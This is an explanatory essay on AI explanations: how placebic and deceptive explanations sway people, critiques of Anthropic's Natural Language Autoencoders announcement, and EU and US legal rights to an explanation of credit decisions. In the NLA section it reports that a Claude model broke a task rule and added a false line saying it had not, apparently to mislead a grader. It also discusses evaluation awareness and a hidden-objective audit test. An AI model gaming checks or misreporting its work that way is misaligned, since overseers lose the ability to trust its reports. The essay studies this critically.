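Researchers can separate persuasion from information by giving people a reason that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the person gave a real reason, being in a rush. With twenty pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when given the real one. People apparently considered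 the reason more carefully when agreeing meant a longer wait.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals and gave no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

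Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments in 2021. People judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI model that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Explanations later had the same effect on Khanna's medical students.

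An explanation can also win trust by leaving something out. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) showed people with relevant expertise explanations of a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender, and asked whether they would trust the model. Participants were much more willing to trust it when the explanation did not mention those factors.

### A language model argues for the wrong answer

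*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested false explanations on 1,192 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise the rating. Some people judged news headlines and others judged trivia. Half of each group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other half also saw a reason. The researchers had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write each reason by completing "This is true because…" or "This is false because…" to match the verdict. About half the verdicts were wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

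These are the reported effects of wrong verdicts on the ratings of news headlines:

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The verdict alone caused most of the harm, and adding a reason increased that harm by a little over 40%. For example, one false headline announced an event by Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care. The reason given for believing it described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh, a detail that made it sound researched.

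The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations persuade better than honest ones. Ratings did move further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but this may only reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation but can lower it by 3 after a deceptive one. The experiment supports the title's claim less well than it supports the claim that a falsehood is more persuasive when it comes with reasons.

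People who did well on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe it after such an explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reviews earlier studies in which plausible advice misled people especially when they lacked prior knowledge, but people who call themselves knowledgeable may not be. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason given did not support the verdict. Readers can notice such a gap without knowing the facts, but they can't tell from the argument alone whether its premises are true.

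An error in the paper shows how hard facts are to check. The paper presents its sample trivia item, "The black box in a plane is black", as true, with an "honest" explanation that the box has matte black paint. The explanation it labels deceptive correctly says that the box is bright orange. This mistake concerns only the trivia items, not the results for headlines.

### Explanations that lowered trust

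Explanations do not always increase trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of them, and lowered it for the most accurate one. Participants distrusted the least accurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. With the 76% classifier, their behaviour showed the most trust when explanations reflected how the classifier worked and the most mistrust when explanations were random. Participants were labelling the same items themselves, so they could often see when a classifier was wrong, which is much harder in the field where Ye and Johnson's auditors worked.

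More recent results are also mixed. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used a system based on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Rules, pictures and written explanations all raised their scores on a trust questionnaire. They also raised scores for familiarity with such systems and for a general tendency to trust automation, although neither measures whether this system deserves trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of a trustworthy system lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the program did one thing instead of another, led to higher trust, even though participants did not consistently prefer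 them.

An explanation designed to win acceptance has to persuade its audience, but it doesn't have to be true. A short explanation that answers the audience's doubts may well persuade them better than a complete one.

### Sources of undeserved force

Fluency is one reason readers accept an explanation. Danry and colleagues found no significant difference between their honest and deceptive explanations in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity, so readers could not use style to tell them apart. Before language models, a well-organised paragraph of reasons was some evidence that its author had done some work, but GPT-3 wrote such paragraphs for whichever verdict it was asked to support.

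People can also trust an explanation because it seems to show the inside of the machine. Šekrst and Geld compare descriptions of activations to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a human player hidden inside. Before a game, its inventor, Wolfgang von Kempelen, would open the cabinet to show the audience the gears, which were real but did not choose the moves. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with that sentence, especially the bad ones. A sentence about a model's activations could well impress readers in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

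An explanation can win acceptance by leaving things out, even when every statement in it is true, as in the loan letter that mentioned only income. Readers likewise judged the bail model by the factors its explanation showed them.

Labels can also imply approval, as "financial stability" did in the lender's letter, and "explanation" is one such label. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) proposes the word "exoplanation" for the text a language model writes when asked why it gave an answer. It argues that presenting this text as an explanation, to a user who expects one, is a dark pattern, a design that leads users into something they would not knowingly choose. That judgement is too broad if it covers every such text, because Mayne and colleagues found that models' accounts of themselves help people predict the models' behaviour. It does apply to an interface that gives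 users no way to tell which kind of account they have.

### When persuasion is legitimate

An explanation can legitimately persuade, as a good argument should. Unlike one designed only to win acceptance, a legitimate explanation would stop being persuasive if the decision were wrong, because the reader would find a step that failed or evidence that did not fit.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its explanations convince a reader to accept 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, which is 90% of each. Of the 90 accepted answers, 80% are right, the same share as among all 100, so the explanations haven't helped the reader distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose the explanations convince the reader to accept the same 72 right answers but only 6 of the wrong ones. Of the 78 accepted answers, 92% are right. The improvement comes entirely from convincing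 the reader to accept fewer wrong answers.

Danry's experiment resembles the first case, because the researchers selected a reason for each side of every headline. The verdicts were also right only about half the time, so participants would have had no reason to change their ratings if they had known this.

Šekrst and Geld draw on a related idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it were it false. Whether an explanation meets this standard depends on the claim it supports. The loan network's −0.78 for unit 2 would have been zero if unit 2 had played no part in the refusal, so it is a fair way to persuade someone that unit 2 did. But it would have been the same even if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full, so it is no reason to think the refusal was right. Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying the 1, by contrast,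 is a fair way to persuade someone that the answer is 95, but not that Haiku calculated it that way.

The reader must also be able to notice when an explanation fails. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw heat maps that marked bone instead of lung, and still followed the biased model. MYCIN's builders came close to this requirement when they asked for explanations that show how the system responds to differences between cases. A physician who changes one test result and sees the same reasons again learns that those reasons don't depend on that result, which no single explanation could show.

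### Making people check

Some designs reduce undue acceptance by making people think before they agree. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people who had to change meals to reduce their carbohydrates. One design made people decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, they reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject the safer one. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

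Another approach is to make the AI's answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the proposed route easy to check. This works only if an easy check exists, such as following a line through a maze by eye. A doctor can't confirm pneumonia in a few seconds by looking at a highlighted patch of an image.

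A system can also frame its explanation as a question instead of an assertion. Danry and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own, in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when the system did this. However, the reader has to do the reasoning, and a question about a missing fact is little use to someone who doesn't know that fact.

### Claude's "thoughts" in the announcement and the paper

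Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", announced the method (NLAs) in May 2026, on the same day that Anthropic published the technical paper. The announcement compares activations to activity in the human brain and states that they encode Claude's thoughts. It also says that earlier tools needed trained researchers to interpret their output, whereas this method "does speak for itself—literally".

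The announcement acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate. Near the end, it calls wrong descriptions the most important limitation and repeats the paper's advice to look for themes and confirm findings by other methods. This advice is sound, but it contradicts the opening, which implies that a readout needs no independent confirmation.

The announcement also uses firmer wording than the paper. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions "suggest" that the model was reasoning about a grader and saw the line as a way to mislead it. In the announcement, NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.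 The false line is strong evidence by itself that something was wrong, but it doesn't show which of several possible states produced it.

The announcement also omits some context for its numbers. It reports that NLAs indicate Claude is aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. It leaves out the paper's warning against taking such percentages at face value. It also leaves out a closer comparison for programming tasks, Claude Code transcripts, 4% of which the measure flagged. The gap between 4% and 26% is still large, so the announcement's main point still holds.

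The announcement describes the hidden-objective test more selectively. It states, "We found that NLAs succeeded in this test," because an automated investigator found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. That is a real improvement, though the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. The announcement adds that the test is artificial and that Anthropic interprets the results cautiously. It omits the condition in which a plain search of the planted documents worked well and the NLA added nothing.

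Šekrst and Geld report that the news site GIGAZINE then described NLAs as converting AI models' thoughts into language, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr as revealing large models' actual thoughts. They blame the announcement for these terms and contrast it with the paper, which they consider careful. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the paper's own summary describes cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was evaluating it. Dubach (2026) was more critical than these outlets, writing on his blog four days after the announcement that the method works but that the press release omits three structural problems.

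The pattern recurred in July with the J-lens. Anthropic told general readers that a word in the J-space is on the model's mind. Martindale (2026) put "thoughts" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, but this did little to settle what Anthropic was claiming. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, notes that both admirers and critics often took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious, when it was drawing an analogy with one theory of conscious thought.

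In Anthropic's defence, a short announcement can't include every qualification, and this one came with training code and working NLAs for several open models. Lek and colleagues used those NLAs to count unsupported claims. By publishing them, Anthropic gave outsiders the means to disprove the boldest statements in its announcement, whereas Kempelen carefully avoided giving outsiders any such means. But most people who read a headline about Claude's thoughts will not run such a test. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious one as proof of innocence.

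They propose that each NLA report have separate fields for identifying an activation and for claiming what it does, with the claim marked as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. The report would also state how often the tool's checkable claims turn out false. They think the separate fields and the error rate may be enough for exploratory work. In an audit, a claim about what an activation does would have to pass an intervention test before going on the record. This would somewhat slow down a tool whose main attraction is that anyone can read its output immediately.

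## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

An auditor can test a description of a model's activations by intervening on the model and watching the result, but a customer whom a company turns away because of a score can only ask for reasons. Courts have to decide what counts as giving them. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

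### A very good rating and a refusal

An Austrian phone operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

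So far it had given her a score and the statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the score had come about. The company still added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, ruled that it had done enough. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, where a court-appointed expert listed what she should receive:

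- the data about her that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's, so that she could check all this. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the scoring system was a neural network, and what the expert asked for would suit an ordinary table of points.

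The Vienna court had noticed that the information CK received showed her credit standing as very good, although she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The explanation she received was therefore apparently unfaithful to the assessment. The court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to disclose, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens when the company claims secrecy.

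Dun & Bradstreet owed the explanation even though the phone operator had refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The company has this duty even if its system is complicated.

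The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. These let them give their side of the case, have a human review an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because most people could not use either. The Court said an account of how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but it only interprets EU law, so it left that decision to the Vienna court.

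The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the favourable result it had reported to CK and the result that led to the refusal. But the Court did not give her everything she would need to check the explanation. The Vienna court had warned that if people had no way to check, companies could supply false information and the right would be worthless.

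The Court ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation protected, because it contains trade secrets or other people's data, must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could, for example, read the whole formula but pass on only the factors and their effect. Austrian law generally denied access whenever granting it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because a country can't decide the outcome of the weighing in advance.

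### A postcode score of 0.713

The fictional loan network shows why the form of an explanation matters. It refused an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a postcode score of 0.9. The lender could send the applicant the two hidden activations, 0.40 and 0.52, and the final score of −0.28. All three figures are correct, but the applicant can do nothing with them and can't tell from them that the lender considered a postcode.

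The lender could instead report the postcode score at which refusal becomes approval, leaving income unchanged. Setting the network's score, 0.7 × 0.6 − 1.5 × postcode + 0.65, to zero gives a threshold of 0.713. The applicant can then check whether the correct postcode score is below it. Suppose the lender used an old address, and the correct postcode score is 0.65. The network's score would then be 0.095, an approval, so the mistake caused the refusal. If the lender had instead recorded an income of 0.6 instead of 0.7, correcting it would raise the score only to −0.21, and the applicant would still be refused.

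The lender can find the threshold by running the network repeatedly with different postcode scores and noting where the answer changes. This works for any model that accepts new inputs, even an opaque one. Perhaps the most practical feature of the Court's suggestion is that companies can explain how a decision depends on the person's data without interpreting hidden activations.

Such an explanation can still mislead, because the lender chooses which change to report. An income of 1.0 would also have secured the loan, as would an income of 0.8 with a postcode score of 0.8. A lender embarrassed about using postcodes might mention only income. The statement would be true, but the applicant would think they had been refused for earning too little. The ruling offers some protection, since people must also be able to learn which of their data the company used.

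The explanation gives the applicant a specific objection, that a person with their income should not be refused a loan because of where they live. But neither the activations nor the threshold shows that the rule is fair.

### Article 86 and the delayed high-risk rules

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds another right for some decisions in which a person takes part. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

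Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 could therefore help an applicant when a loan officer reads the network's score and then signs the refusal. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of the GDPR. That seems right for a case like CK's, where the GDPR already applied, but less so for the loan officer's.

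It is harder to say when anyone can use the right. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that date for the Act as a whole.

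In December 2026, Article 86 is formally in force, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are not. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, these provisions put a private lender's existing system outside Article 86 now, and keep it outside after December 2027 unless someone substantially redesigns it. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, but until one does, a refused borrower has a stronger legal basis under the GDPR. That could also change, because in August the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

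### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must say more than that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed the lender's internal standards.

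The official commentary on the rule requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored, even when the applicant can't see how those factors relate to creditworthiness. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One method it suggests for choosing them is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed.

Suppose those people have an average income of 0.5 and an average postcode score of 0.65. Multiplied by its weight, income contributes 0.42 to our applicant's score and 0.35 to theirs, so income was not the problem. Postcode contributes −1.35 to the applicant's score and −0.975 to theirs, a shortfall of 0.375. The notice would therefore list the postcode as the reason. It would not have to include how the postcode counted against the applicant, or what postcode score would have been low enough.

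| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | Based on certain high-risk AI systems, with significant effects | Refusals of credit, however made |
| What the person can learn | How the company used their data to reach the result | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The principal reasons |
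| Possible answer to the loan applicant | "Your postcode score was 0.9. At 0.713 we would have approved the loan." | "The network advised refusal, mainly because of your postcode, and a loan officer agreed." | "Postcode" |

The American answer is the least informative, but applicants get it without suing, and an applicant with a wrong address on file could spot the mistake from that one word. The same Act also bans discrimination, so a lender that accurately reports using postcodes may still be breaking the law by using them.

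### Whether people should get more

The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. It complains that people judged by obscure algorithms cannot tell why they got a decision or whether it was fair. Giving people a threshold does much more to explain the decision than to show whether it was fair. Discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants, and a refused borrower can see only their own case.

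It may also be wrong to favour reasons that a person can act on. Hardly anyone will move house to get a loan, so the figure of 0.713 is close to useless as advice. If an explanation included only practical advice, the applicant would only be told to earn more. But an applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know about the postcode, because they may think it should never have counted.

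CK's experience is the best argument for demanding more. The explanation she received seems to have been wrong, but she could not have shown this from the explanation alone. A court, with an expert's help, had to set out what a proper check would involve.

But much of what the expert wanted would not have helped her directly. Few customers could use the formula, and the list of scores might have exposed other people's data. Publishing a formula can also help applicants game it, such as by giving a relative's address in a better-rated district. A full account of a large neural network may not even be available, since researchers could trace only part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku computes. A lender legally required to explain such a network completely would be tempted to make up a plausible explanation instead. Many applicants would probably believe it, since medical students followed GPT-4o's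 persuasive reasons for wrong answers.

These objections to giving the applicant more information apply much less to a regulator. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company under the GDPR. With the loan network and its records, the authority could confirm the 0.713 threshold, compare refusals across districts and check whether postcodes predict repayment. The applicant would get a short explanation that the authority could verify.

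But an authority will seldom look unless somebody complains, and complaining takes persistence. According to the Sozialministerium's companion manual for businesses, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Yet in March 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*, the Court ruled that companies may refuse a request for personal data made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. Few people will pursue a €10-a-month contract for as long as CK did. She won her first judgment in October 2019, the Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions more than five years later, and the case then went back to Vienna.
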